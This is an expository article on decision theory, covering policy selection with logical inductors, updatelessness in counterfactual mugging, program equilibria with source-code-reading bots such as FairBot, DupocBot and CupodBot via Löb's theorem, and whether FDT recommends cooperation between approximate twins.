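The later beliefs have the same role as a letter or a visible box in earlier problems. On rare occasions the algorithm picks a policy at random instead, so that the inductor can learn what the less attractive policies lead to. The early inductor may also be unable to reason about a number as large as *n*, so it scores the policies for an unspecified problem that has the same early bound.

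In Demski's version of Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor runs the inductor to an intermediate round *g*(*n*). By round *n*, the agent can work out exactly what the predictor did.

| Round | What happens |
|---|---|
| ***f*(*n*)** | The agent selects the policy of taking one box whatever she later learns. |
| ***g*(*n*)** | The predictor has enough computing power to reproduce that selection, so he fills the box. |
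| ***n*** | The agent can prove that the box is full, but her policy makes no use of the proof. |

The early bound must be sufficiently small compared with *g*(*n*). Otherwise the predictor cannot reproduce the agent's selection, and she may already know his prediction when she selects. If he fills the box whenever he gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%, she can raise her average payoff slightly, to $1,000,050, by taking both boxes 5% of the time. If he instead puts in money in proportion to that probability, she does best by always taking one box.

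Demski acknowledged that this explains little, calling policy selection "just a dirty trick". The results are also asymptotic, meaning they describe what the agent eventually does as *n* grows. A slower-growing *f* keeps the agent ignorant of more facts when it selects a policy, but also delays when it starts selecting sensible ones.

### No principled time to stop

The early bound has to fall after the inductor's beliefs become sensible and before the inductor computes whatever the agent would be better off not using. Such a time isn't guaranteed to exist. Logical induction gives essentially no assurance about the quality of early beliefs, as Demski noted in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*. At a minimum, those beliefs would have to reflect how poor they are, so that the agent doesn't commit to something foolish. She could select the policy of thinking longer before deciding,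 but against the weak predictor that may cost her the million.

Demski also described thinking longer as a kind of updating, which is awkward for a theory that is supposed to avoid updating. Proving that the box is empty rules out possibilities, just as looking inside would.

Commenters on the 2017 post proposed ways around the problem. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for problems of this kind at the start and decide then how to handle them. Demski answered that the inductor's initial beliefs would be too poor for the agent to recognise such problems. Richard Ngo suggested adding a level, so that the beliefs at round *f*(*f*(*n*)) determine how to use those at round *f*(*n*), which determine how to use those at round *n*. Martín Soto, who later worked with Demski on the subject, replied that more levels give more protection but mean that the agent makes the first decision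 when it knows even less.

In another of Demski's examples, there may be no right time to select a policy. Someone builds an agent to plant flowers, but gives her a utility function that ranks planting them below not planting them and above never existing. He runs her program only if he can foresee that she will plant them. Policy selection gives the right answer if she selects her policy before she knows whether she exists. But if the inductor starts with axioms about her or with her sense data, she can infer too soon that she exists.

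At least one problem seems to defeat every choice of *f*. In this problem, a troll blows up a bridge if and only if the agent crosses it as one of her random experiments. Staying put is worth 5, crossing safely 10, and being blown up 0. According to a proof sketch that Demski attributes mainly to "Sam", any agent whose early bound keeps growing will eventually find an argument that crossing leads to 0, and will then avoid the bridge except when experimenting. Paul Christiano doubted the proof sketch, and Demski agreed that it needed more careful checking.

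### Ignorance about a digit

The same early bound determines which mathematical facts an agent can be updateless about. Barnett's benefactor poses a problem known in the literature as counterfactual mugging. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of pi. If the digit is odd, the benefactor asks the agent for $100. If it is even, he gives her $1,000, but only if she would have paid had it been odd. As with the coin, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average before she knows the digit, but once she knows it is odd, paying only loses her $100.

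An agent using policy selection pays if the digit is too hard to compute by round *f*(*n*). With a slower-growing *f*, the agent would also pay for easier digits, but would again take longer to start making sensible choices.

An agent who has seen a coin land can return to the beliefs she held before the flip, but she may have no comparable earlier beliefs about mathematics. Scott Garrabrant pointed out in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) that a logical inductor's beliefs do not consist of a prior and a series of updates. Researchers also tried a "universal inductor", which *Doubts about Updatelessness* describes as roughly a logical inductor that is shown nothing. But *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* reports that this made the agent updateless about which logical theory she was in, when she needed to be updateless about what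 particular computations return. Demski's *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017) offers a substitute, but it requires a satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals.

Garrabrant gave a more general explanation in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017). In the usual models, the agent knows all of mathematics from the start and learns only about the world. Her first self can therefore choose a policy it fully understands, and her later selves can follow that policy without thinking. If she also learns mathematics, her first self is too weak to store an act for every possible discovery. It has to choose a complicated program and trust that program, much as a person might have to trust a more capable AI. Demski and colleagues similarly consider it infeasible to build a powerful agent that settles its whole policy in one big computation.

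### What to let a decision depend on

Soto argues that these difficulties come from a trade-off that no theory can remove. Learning the digit may help the agent in many situations, but if her acts then depend on it, she can no longer cooperate with the self who would have found the other answer. If she knew the digit would matter only on a quiz show, she could commit to computing it there and forgetting it afterwards, but usually she doesn't know in advance where a fact will be useful or harmful.

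Soto argues against her learning everything and then deciding what to use, because if this decision depends on what she has learned, she has already lost the benefit of not updating. Otherwise, she has made it from her old beliefs, which may be wrong.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents still respond to information and so have no reason to avoid it. Demski had answered MacAskill in much the same way. Agent Simulates Predictor partly supports Yudkowsky's objection. An agent with a suitable early policy loses nothing by computing the prediction, because her act does not depend on it. Soto accepted the correction and said he had caricatured updateless agents as scared of information. But he maintained that the agent still has to decide beforehand which facts her acts may depend on, and that agents with different priors will decide differently.

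Another reader proposed that an agent update on computations but not on observations. This rule never discourages her from thinking, and it keeps the benefits of updatelessness in problems where she learns something by looking. An agent who follows it forgoes the $450 in the digit case, which the reader was willing to accept because such cases seemed rare. She would also forgo the million against the weak predictor once she had computed his prediction. Soto, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine, doubted that anyone can sharply separate computational from empirical information. The reader replied that the rule is easy to state for an agent with a prior over universes and a defined channel for observations.

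A different approach lets the agent revise the prior itself. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), consider agents who have failed to conceive of some relevant possibilities. When such an agent thinks of a new one, she revises her prior to include it and reconsiders her plan using the revised prior. *Open-minded updatelessness* also shows that two attractive properties, optimality by the agent's prior and safety from exploitation, can conflict when awareness grows. Macé, Clifton and Kollin prefer optimality. Soto thinks the paper explores the trade-off without removing it.

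Demski came to favour some compromise of this kind in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). Suppose the benefactor returns every week, asks for $100 because of the same digit, and says that he would have paid $10,000 a week had it been different. An agent following standard UDT pays forever. Demski considers a rule called Eventual Learning, under which the agent uses a prior that lags behind her current beliefs but eventually absorbs each fact, so she pays for a while and then stops. An agent using policy selection would stop too, since the early bound keeps growing and will eventually be large enough to compute any given digit.

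Demski wants the rule because a realistic agent has to learn which problem she is in. If her prior gives a 50% chance to a world of lizards who richly reward updateful behaviour, UDT recommends refusing the benefactor on Earth, no matter how much evidence she has that the lizards do not exist.

An imagined critic in the essay objects that an agent who updates at all has an incentive to rewrite herself to stop updating. Demski answers that an agent with a broad and ignorant prior might rewrite herself anyway, and that nobody had proved UDT stable in this respect. A year later, Demski and colleagues sketched a proof that, under a fairness assumption, UDT1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification. But the assumption excludes Dai's time-limited predictor, against which a slow one-boxer would gain $1,000,000 by rewriting herself as a fast one.

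## Programs that read each other's code

In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent can read the predictor's entire program, but the predictor can reason only briefly about the agent's. Game theorists study a more even case, in which two players each submit a program to play a Prisoner's Dilemma and each program receives the other's source code before it acts. The programs need not be copies of each other.

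### Programs as strategies

Alice and Bob each choose a program from a set Σ. Every program in Σ takes another program's code as its input, always finishes, and returns "cooperate" or "defect". Let run(π ∥ ρ) be the act that program π returns when its input is the code of ρ. If Alice submits π and Bob submits ρ, the outcome is the pair of acts

outcome(π, ρ) = (run(π ∥ ρ), run(ρ ∥ π)),

and the players receive the payoffs for that pair. Two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither player could get more by submitting a different program while the other player's program stayed the same. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, although R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had described such games in the 1980s.

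A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of a larger game in which the strategies are programs. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, point out that this lets a theorist take the standpoint of Alice and Bob, who submit the programs, and ignore that of the programs themselves. Submitting a different program has ordinary causal effects, so even a causal decision theorist can compare the options without logical counterfactuals. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that this sidesteps the question of how the program itself should reason.

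Players who can read each other's code may still fail to cooperate. Suppose both submit DefectBot, a program that always defects. Each gets 1, and neither could get more by switching programs, because the other would still defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, that every Nash equilibrium in which the players do not randomise can still be reached as a program equilibrium.

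Here each program observes the other's code, so its policy gives an act for every program it might meet. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates a program's semantics, the function it computes, from its syntax, the text that represents it. The two programs' policies are not enough to determine the outcome, because what Bob's program does depends on the text of Alice's program, and many different texts could produce her policy.

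### Identical code

CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. It needs a copy of its own code to make the comparison. Either the rules supply one or the programmer provides it by *quining*, a technique for writing programs that reproduce their own text.

If both players submit CliqueBot, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If Alice submits anything else, Bob's CliqueBot defects, so she gets at most 1. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium. CliqueBot is also *unexploitable*, the term used in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) for a program that never cooperates with one that defects against it. Tennenholtz used programs of this kind to prove a *folk theorem* for games in general. The theorem is that program equilibria can give the players any payoffs they could achieve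 by choosing their strategies independently, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on her.

This cooperation is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of adding a comment, a line of text that the computer ignores. The original program and the commented one defect against each other because their texts differ, so two players who had the same idea but wrote it down slightly differently get 1 each. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

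The comment changes the program's policy, since the original cooperates only with the uncommented text and the new version only with the commented text. But a rewording can prevent cooperation even when it leaves the policy unchanged. Suppose Alice's program stores a copy of CliqueBot's text and cooperates only if the other program matches that copy. Its policy is the same as CliqueBot's, but its text is different, so Bob's CliqueBot defects against it. Alice gets 0, when submitting CliqueBot would have given her 3. Bob's program thus violates the fairness assumption of Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, under which an agent's payoff depends only on its effective behaviour.

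One possible repair is to give CliqueBot a list of acceptable texts. Barasz and colleagues object that somebody would have to draw up the list in advance, so the programs would not be working out for themselves whom to cooperate with. Another is to have it cooperate with any program that computes the same function. But by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can always tell from a program's code what function it computes.

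### Proving that the other program cooperates

FairBot is a program that cooperates if it finds a proof, in Peano arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Vladimir Slepnev came up with the idea, and Barasz and colleagues published it. If Peano arithmetic proves nothing false, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and defects against DefectBot, which always defects.

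It is harder to see what two FairBots do, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and what each can prove depends on what the other can prove about it. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, gives the answer. It states that if Peano arithmetic proves □P → P, then it proves P, where □P is the arithmetical sentence "P has a proof in Peano arithmetic".

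By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves "if P has a proof, then P" only for sentences P that it can prove.

Barasz and colleagues apply the theorem to two FairBots whose code may differ. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1.

1. FairBot 2 cooperates if A has a proof, so □A → B. Likewise, □B → A. Peano arithmetic can prove both facts from the two programs' definitions.
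2. Therefore, if A and B both have proofs, both are true.
3. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each part. So □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "A and B".

Both FairBots can therefore find the proofs they need, so both cooperate. The argument doesn't require their code to be identical, so they could be written in different programming languages, or even use different axioms if those axioms have enough in common.

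The proof of Löb's theorem replaces the endless regress with a sentence that refers to itself. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) outline the proof for this case in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. They assume that arithmetic proves □P → P, and construct a sentence Ψ equivalent to "if Ψ has a proof, then P". If Ψ has a proof, arithmetic can also prove that Ψ has a proof, and the two together give a proof of P. P is then true by the assumption. This shows that if Ψ has a proof, then P, which is what Ψ states. Arithmetic can carry out this reasoning, so Ψ has a proof, and P follows.

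FairBot is not strictly a program, because no algorithm can always determine whether a proof exists. Critch and colleagues therefore use a bounded version called DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which Duclaux and colleagues write as DupocBot(*k*). It checks every possible proof of up to *k* characters, cooperates if one proves that the other program cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Andrew Critch proved a bounded form of Löb's theorem, which implies that two DupocBots cooperate once *k* is large enough.

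Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty to predict this result. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% guessed that the search would fail and the programs would defect.

Two DupocBots are a program equilibrium for much the same reason as two CliqueBots. If Alice switches to a program that defects against DupocBot, Bob's DupocBot cannot prove that her program cooperates, so it defects too and she gets 1. If she switches to a program that cooperates, she gets at most 3.

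How large *k* must be is an open problem, and Levine (2026) recommends it to mathematicians in *Math for AI Safety*. An exhaustive search takes time exponential in the length of the proof, but Critch and colleagues reply that a search could try likely proofs first. If the first string it checked were the proof of mutual cooperation, both programs would finish in a fraction of a second.

Barasz and colleagues see a different fault in FairBot, which gets 3 from CooperateBot when it could get 5 by defecting. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program defects against DefectBot. It cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots, but defects against CooperateBot. To prove the added condition, it needs the further axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot only because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and without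 the axiom PrudentBot cannot rule out that arithmetic proves everything, including that falsehood.

### The same rule with the opposite default

Critch and colleagues also define a mirror image of DupocBot called CupodBot(*k*), for "cooperate unless proof of defection". It searches for a proof of up to *k* characters that the other program defects against it. If it finds one, it defects; otherwise, it cooperates.

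Against an opponent whose act is already settled, the two programs do the same thing, provided *k* is large enough for a simple proof:

| Opponent | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | finds a proof of cooperation, so cooperates | finds no proof of defection, so cooperates |
| **Always defects** | finds no proof of cooperation, so defects | finds a proof of defection, so defects |

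Anyone who tested CupodBot and DupocBot on such opponents would conclude that both follow the rule "do what the other program does". If anything, CupodBot looks more generous, because it never defects against a program that cooperates with it, whereas DupocBot is only guaranteed never to cooperate with a program that defects. According to Critch and colleagues, many readers have therefore expected CupodBots to cooperate more easily.

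The opposite is true. Let P be the statement that CupodBot defects against CupodBot. If P has a short enough proof, CupodBot will find it and defect, which makes P true. By the bounded form of Löb's theorem, P then does have such a proof when *k* is large, so both CupodBots find it and defect. The argument is the one for two DupocBots with the acts exchanged. When DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. With the usual payoffs, and the row player's payoff first, the four pairings give:

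| | Other is DupocBot | Other is CupodBot |
|---|---|---|
| **DupocBot** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| **CupodBot** | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |

A player who had to submit one of these two programs would do better with DupocBot, whichever one the other player chose.

When two programs make the same choice, the statement they try to prove determines whether they both cooperate or both defect. The rule "do what the other program does" cannot explain these results, because the programs would be following it in either case. In the mixed pairing, neither program follows the rule. DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, because each searches for a proof, fails to find one, and falls back on its default.

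The outcome also depends on how long the programs search. If *k* is too small to write down the statement they are trying to prove, every search fails. Two CupodBots then cooperate by default and get 3 each, while two DupocBots defect and get 1 each. For large *k* both results reverse, so two CupodBots would do better if they could not analyse each other. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions might face the same problem. Two organisations that cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other could start to defect once they publish their internal rules. They should therefore adopt policies more like DupocBot's before publishing.

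DupocBot and CupodBot both cooperate with DupocBot and defect against CupodBot. If these were the only opponents, the two programs would have the same policy. Yet DupocBot gets 3 against DupocBot and 5 against CupodBot, while CupodBot gets 0 and 1, purely because the opponents respond differently to the two programs.

Duclaux and colleagues compared DupocBot and CupodBot on a library of eight programs that includes both. The two choose the same act against at least six of the eight. The other two programs first check what their opponent would do against DefectBot, and what DupocBot does against them depends on an unsolved problem about the lengths of proofs. If the problem is resolved one way, DupocBot and CupodBot choose the same act against all eight. Their complete policies differ either way, because one can write a program that defects only against DupocBot. DupocBot defects against that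 program, and CupodBot cooperates with it.

### Swapping the names of the two acts

In 2022 the result for the mixed pairing was only a conjecture. Critch and colleagues had considered a symmetry argument. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns DupocBot into CupodBot, so the two programs should take opposite actions when they meet. Since DupocBot is unexploitable, it must be the one that defects.

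They noticed a gap in this argument. Swapping cooperation and defection in the programs does not swap them inside the system that checks proofs. If that system represents cooperation by 1 and defection by 0, for example, a proof about cooperation may differ in length from the corresponding proof about defection. A search with a fixed limit might then find one proof but not the other.

Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by building a proof system, S, that treats the acts alike. They added two symbols to Peano arithmetic, one for each act, with an axiom stating that one symbol equals 0 and the other equals 1, but not which is which. The length of a proof in S is its number of symbols, whatever the symbols are. The argument then has five steps:

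1. Exchange the two act symbols throughout any proof in S. The result is a proof of the exchanged statement, with the same length.
2. Exchange the acts throughout DupocBot's code, including in the statement that it tries to prove. The result is CupodBot.
3. In any match, exchanging the acts in both programs therefore reverses what each program does, because every search succeeds or fails exactly as before.
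4. Suppose DupocBot plays *a* against CupodBot, and CupodBot plays *b* in reply. After the exchange, CupodBot plays the opposite of *a* against DupocBot. But this is the same match, in which CupodBot plays *b*. So *b* is the opposite of *a*.
5. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

This holds for every *k*, whereas the results for two DupocBots and two CupodBots hold only when *k* is large.

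A sentence of arithmetic can refer to a program only through a number that encodes it, and exchanging the act symbols leaves an ordinary number unchanged. The exchange would therefore turn a statement that DupocBot cooperates into a statement that DupocBot defects, but the argument works only if the new statement is about CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues therefore refer to each program by an expression that contains the act symbols, so that exchanging the symbols in DupocBot's expression gives CupodBot's.

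They also checked the whole argument in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months, but readers don't have to trust the agents, because Lean checks every step. Readers only need to confirm that ten definitions mean what they should. The proof settles the question for S, but Critch and colleagues had left their proof system largely unspecified, and the argument does not cover systems that treat the two acts differently.

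The same work also showed that the expected answer to one of Critch and colleagues' easy exercises was wrong. The exercise concerns DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program defects". Critch and colleagues expected DIMCID to cooperate with CooperateBot, but for large *k* it defects against every program. In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false. If DIMCID finds a proof of its statement, it defects, which makes "I cooperate" false and the statement true whatever the other program does. Löb's theorem then guarantees that the proof exists. FDT's logical counterfactuals therefore can't simply be the "if … then" statements that an agent can prove about itself.

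Duclaux and colleagues examined 78 pairings among twelve programs and settled 69. The other nine depend on how long a proof must be to show that a search has failed, and such a proof doesn't always fit within the search's own limit. One example is a program that searches for a proof that it will defect, and cooperates only if it finds one. Finding the proof would make its conclusion false, so the search must fail, and the program defects. A proof that the search fails would also show that the program defects, so if it fitted within the same limit, the search would have found it.

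Duclaux and colleagues' bounded version of PrudentBot runs into this difficulty. Depending on the answer, two bounded PrudentBots may both cooperate or both defect.

### Programs that run each other

A program can also predict its opponent's action by running the opponent's code. If both programs do this, they simulate each other forever. Caspar Oesterheld's *ε-grounded FairBot* avoids this by cooperating with a small probability ε without running the opponent. Otherwise, it runs the opponent with its own code as the input and copies the resulting action.

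With ε set at 1%, two of these programs create a chain of simulations averaging about a hundred programs. The last program cooperates without running anything, and each earlier one copies the move of the one after it, so both players get 3. A player who submitted DefectBot instead would average only 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that simulation-based programs respond the same way to any two opponents that behave alike, so adding a comment to an opponent's code makes no difference. Simulation-based programs are also easier to use than programs that search for proofs when the opponent is something like a large neural network, about which it may be impossible to prove anything useful.

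*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that the two approaches are compatible, since ε-grounded FairBot and FairBot cooperate with each other. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates. In that case ε-grounded FairBot does cooperate, either unconditionally or by copying FairBot, so Löb's theorem implies that the proof exists. ε-grounded FairBot also cooperates with a version of PrudentBot adjusted to allow for its occasional unconditional cooperation. CliqueBot cooperates with none of these programs.

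This result counts against the view that players must share an algorithm to cooperate. ε-grounded FairBot, which runs its opponent's code, cooperates with FairBot, which searches for proofs. DupocBot and CupodBot fail to cooperate with each other even though they conduct almost the same search.

With three players, simulation may never end unless ε is large, because a program that runs both of the others creates up to two new simulations for each one it starts. Cooper and colleagues solve this by controlling the random numbers that the simulated programs receive. Their programs in effect play an imaginary repeated game, which is also how Demski reads FairBot. If all the programs can see a common source of random numbers, they can reach any payoffs that the players could achieve by coordinating, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold her down to. Without that source, no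 simulation-based program can reach all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

### When players see only part of the code

Real agents seldom see each other's complete code. They might know only which company built the other agent, or see a single score for how similar it is to them. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a *belief*, a probability for each program the other player might have submitted. A *transparency map* τ determines the belief that each submitted program produces. Under full transparency, the belief assigns probability 1 to the correct program. Under no transparency, every program produces the same belief.

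Suppose Bob's program reads only the first page of Alice's. Alice can submit a program whose first page is the same as DupocBot's and whose second page makes it defect. Bob's program will treat it as it would treat DupocBot, so Alice gains by defecting, just as she would in the ordinary game.

Duclaux and colleagues turn this into a theorem. A player has *undetectable deviations* if, for any program π she might submit, any belief μ her program might receive, and any act *x*, there is a program ρ in Σ that meets two conditions:

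- The other player's program receives the same belief from ρ as from π.
- ρ plays *x* when it receives μ.

If both players can deviate undetectably, the outcomes of the pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. ("Pure" means that the players do not randomise over programs or acts.) In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

In any pure program equilibrium, Alice can switch to a program that gives Bob's program the same belief as her original program does, but plays a best reply to his act. Bob's program then acts as before. Since the original pair was an equilibrium, the switch cannot raise her payoff, so her original act was already a best reply. The same argument applies to Bob, so their acts form a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, programs that always play the acts of a pure Nash equilibrium form a program equilibrium under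 any transparency map.

Cooperation can be a pure equilibrium only if what a program observes reveals something about the other program's behaviour. Revealing a lot of code is not enough if a player can change the program's action by editing the part that stays hidden.

Duclaux and colleagues also measured how cooperation changes between no transparency and full transparency. They used the eight-program library and a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 3 for defecting alone and −1 for cooperating alone. They calculated every equilibrium, including those in which players randomise over programs, and simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common.

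At full transparency, the equilibria fell into three groups. In one, the programs always cooperate and each player gets 2. In another, they always defect and each player gets 0. The third contains a single equilibrium in which both programs cooperate 11 times in 18, for an average payoff of 1.5. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits DupocBot with a probability of at least one in nine, and no other program appears in all of them. All 1,000 simulated populations, started from random mixtures, ended in full cooperation. When the researchers added one program that cooperates with everyone except DupocBot and another that cooperates with everyone except CupodBot, 97.5% of populations still ended in full cooperation.

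For partial transparency, the researchers adapted each program to work with a belief about its opponent. The adapted program applies its original rule to every opponent the belief allows, and cooperates if the opponents with which that rule would cooperate have a total probability of at least α, the level of *caution*. The beliefs give more probability to programs that resemble the one actually submitted. One measure of resemblance was how often two programs choose the same act against the library, and the other was how similar their code is. Transparency *t* is the average share of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes. The researchers varied it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01.

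The table gives the lowest transparency at which a fully cooperative equilibrium exists:

| Caution α | Resemblance in behaviour | Resemblance in code |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| **0.6** | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| **0.7** | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| **0.8** | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| **0.9** | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| **1.0** | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With α = 0.8 and resemblance in behaviour, every equilibrium at *t* = 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, the next step up, full cooperation is also an equilibrium, and all the simulated populations ended up cooperating. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled and both programs cooperated about 20% of the time. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency.

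Resemblance in code supports cooperation at lower transparency than resemblance in behaviour does when programs are less cautious, but the reverse holds at α = 0.8 and 0.9.

These numbers depend on the library and assume one answer to the unsolved problem about proof lengths. Under the other answer, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but each level of caution no longer has a single threshold. Because the library has only eight programs, learning which one an opponent resembles also reveals a good deal about what it will do. If the library also contained look-alikes of each program that between them played every act, the theorem on undetectable deviations would apply and no pure equilibrium would be cooperative.

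## Near-copies that approximate the same theory differently

Two agents that meet by chance will seldom be exact copies, and often neither can read the other's code. They might still both try to follow functional decision theory (FDT). Suppose neither has time to score every possible policy, so one scores a random sample, while the other uses rules of thumb to discard most policies and scores the rest. They are then using different decision procedures to approximate the same decision theory.

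Sylvester Kollin argues in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* that under FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares formulate it, these two agents should defect against each other.

### Two approximations in one diagram

FDT recommends cooperating with an exact copy because both players' acts depend on the output of a single function. Two different approximations are two functions, so Kollin gives each its own variable. He also draws an arrow to each from the ideal theory, since both agents are trying to do what it would recommend:

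- ideal theory → her approximation → her act
- ideal theory → the other's approximation → the other's act

When an FDT agent supposes that her own approximation gives a different output, she cuts the arrow leading into it from the ideal theory. This leaves the other player's act fixed, so defecting dominates and she defects. The other agent reasons the same way, and they get 1 each. CDT agents defect against exact copies for the same reason, except that they cut an arrow in a physical model.

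Because conditioning on an act leaves the links in the causal graph intact, an agent who does so can treat her cooperation as evidence about what the ideal theory recommends, and so about what the other approximation will do. Kollin therefore prefers updateless EDT, which conditions on the algorithm's output instead of intervening on it, as FDT does.

He suggests that each approximation gives the ideal theory's answer with some probability, which depends on things like computing power, and that the two err independently. Suppose the probability is 90% for both, and the agent thinks the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend either act. The two approximations agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. So if she cooperates, she can be 82% confident that the other agent does too.

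In this model, her act is evidence about the other agent's act only if she is unsure what the ideal theory recommends. If she knew that it recommends cooperating, the other agent would cooperate with probability 90% whatever she did. She would then expect 2.7 from cooperating and 4.6 from defecting, so conditioning would also lead her to defect. As Kollin says, small differences between approximations have little effect on conditional probabilities, but the correlation can still disappear if an agent learns too much about what the theory recommends. He allows for this by requiring that nothing "screens off" one agent's act from the other's.

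### How likely a match has to be

Suppose an agent believes that the other agent will match her act with probability *m*, whichever act she chooses. With Hofstadter's payoffs, she expects 3*m* from cooperating, since she gets 3 if the other agent matches her and nothing otherwise. She expects *m* + 5(1 − *m*) = 5 − 4*m* from defecting. Cooperating is better when 3*m* > 5 − 4*m*, so *m* must exceed 5/7, or about 71%. The two approximations in the example meet this condition, with an expected payoff of 2.46 from cooperating and 1.72 from defecting.

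A high rate of agreement does not by itself justify cooperation. Two agents who each independently cooperate 95% of the time will make the same choice in 90.5% of games, but each could defect without making the other any less likely to cooperate. An agent needs to know the probability *a* that the other cooperates if she does, and the probability *d* that the other cooperates if she defects. Cooperating is worth 3*a* and defecting is worth 1 + 4*d*.

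| Other player | *a* | *d* | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact copy** | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| **Matches her with probability 82%** | 0.82 | 0.18 | 2.46 | 1.72 |
| **Cooperates 95% of the time, independently** | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.85 | 4.8 |
| **Always cooperates** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

An FDT agent fills in these columns differently, because she counts only the cases where both players run the same function. Let *r* be the probability that the other agent happens to use exactly her approximation. If it does not, its act is fixed, and it cooperates with some probability *q*. Cooperating then beats defecting by

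2*r* − (1 − *r*)(1 + *q*),

which is positive when *r* exceeds (1 + *q*)/(3 + *q*). This threshold lies between one third and one half.

It is lower than 5/7 but much harder to reach. Kollin argues that there are probably infinitely many ways to approximate a theory, and the slightest difference between two of them breaks the link. The chance that two agents use exactly the same one is then far too small to make cooperation worthwhile.

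How small the chance of sameness must be before FDT stops recommending cooperation depends on the payoffs. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the game, where mutual cooperation pays $1,000,000 and defecting always gains $1,000, the same calculation gives a threshold of one in a thousand. If mutual cooperation pays enough, even a remote chance of sameness would make FDT recommend it. Kollin's argument holds for Yudkowsky and Soares's version only if the chance is below one in a thousand, which is plausible if every detail of an approximation counts and less plausible if only some do.

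### Which computations count as the same

One objection is that both agents might compute the ideal answer exactly in a problem as simple as a Prisoner's Dilemma, even if they use different shortcuts for harder problems. Soares made a similar point about the stag hunt, where he thought a short shared calculation was enough.

Kollin replies that the agents would have to draw the line between easy and hard problems in exactly the same place. He treats a decision theory as a table that lists an act for every situation. Each variable in his diagram stands for a whole table or part of one. If the part that one agent solves exactly contains even one situation that the other's lacks, the two parts are different logical statements. An agent with more computing power would probably solve more problems exactly, so he expects such differences to be normal.

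A reader objected that this takes the rules for logical variables too seriously. People add such variables to a causal model to get useful predictions about what happens when they decide something. Different agents can reasonably choose different variables, so the history of an agent's software need not determine which ones its model must contain. On this view, an agent whose approximation nearly always agrees with another's could represent both approximations with one variable and cooperate.

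The reply weakens Kollin's conclusion that FDT must recommend defection, but it leaves FDT without a definite recommendation until someone chooses the variables. If two agents share a variable only when their whole tables match, hardly anyone but exact copies will cooperate. If they share one whenever they give the same answer in the present game, a program that always cooperates counts as a copy of any agent that cooperates, even though it would still cooperate if that agent defected. A useful rule has to fall between these two, and it seems to need the kind of information that *a* and *d* provide.

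Kollin also considers a trick in which each agent imagines that she *is* the ideal theory. Each knows that the other's approximation depends on that theory, so she could imagine that her choice affects the other's. But if she expects the other to imagine the same thing and therefore cooperate, she does better by defecting. The other agent can reason the same way, so both defect.

The argument has less force where one approximation is derived from another. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts by approximating the agent's approximation, his prediction depends on her approximation, and FDT can still recommend taking one box. If he is only a good psychologist, Kollin thinks FDT might recommend taking both boxes.

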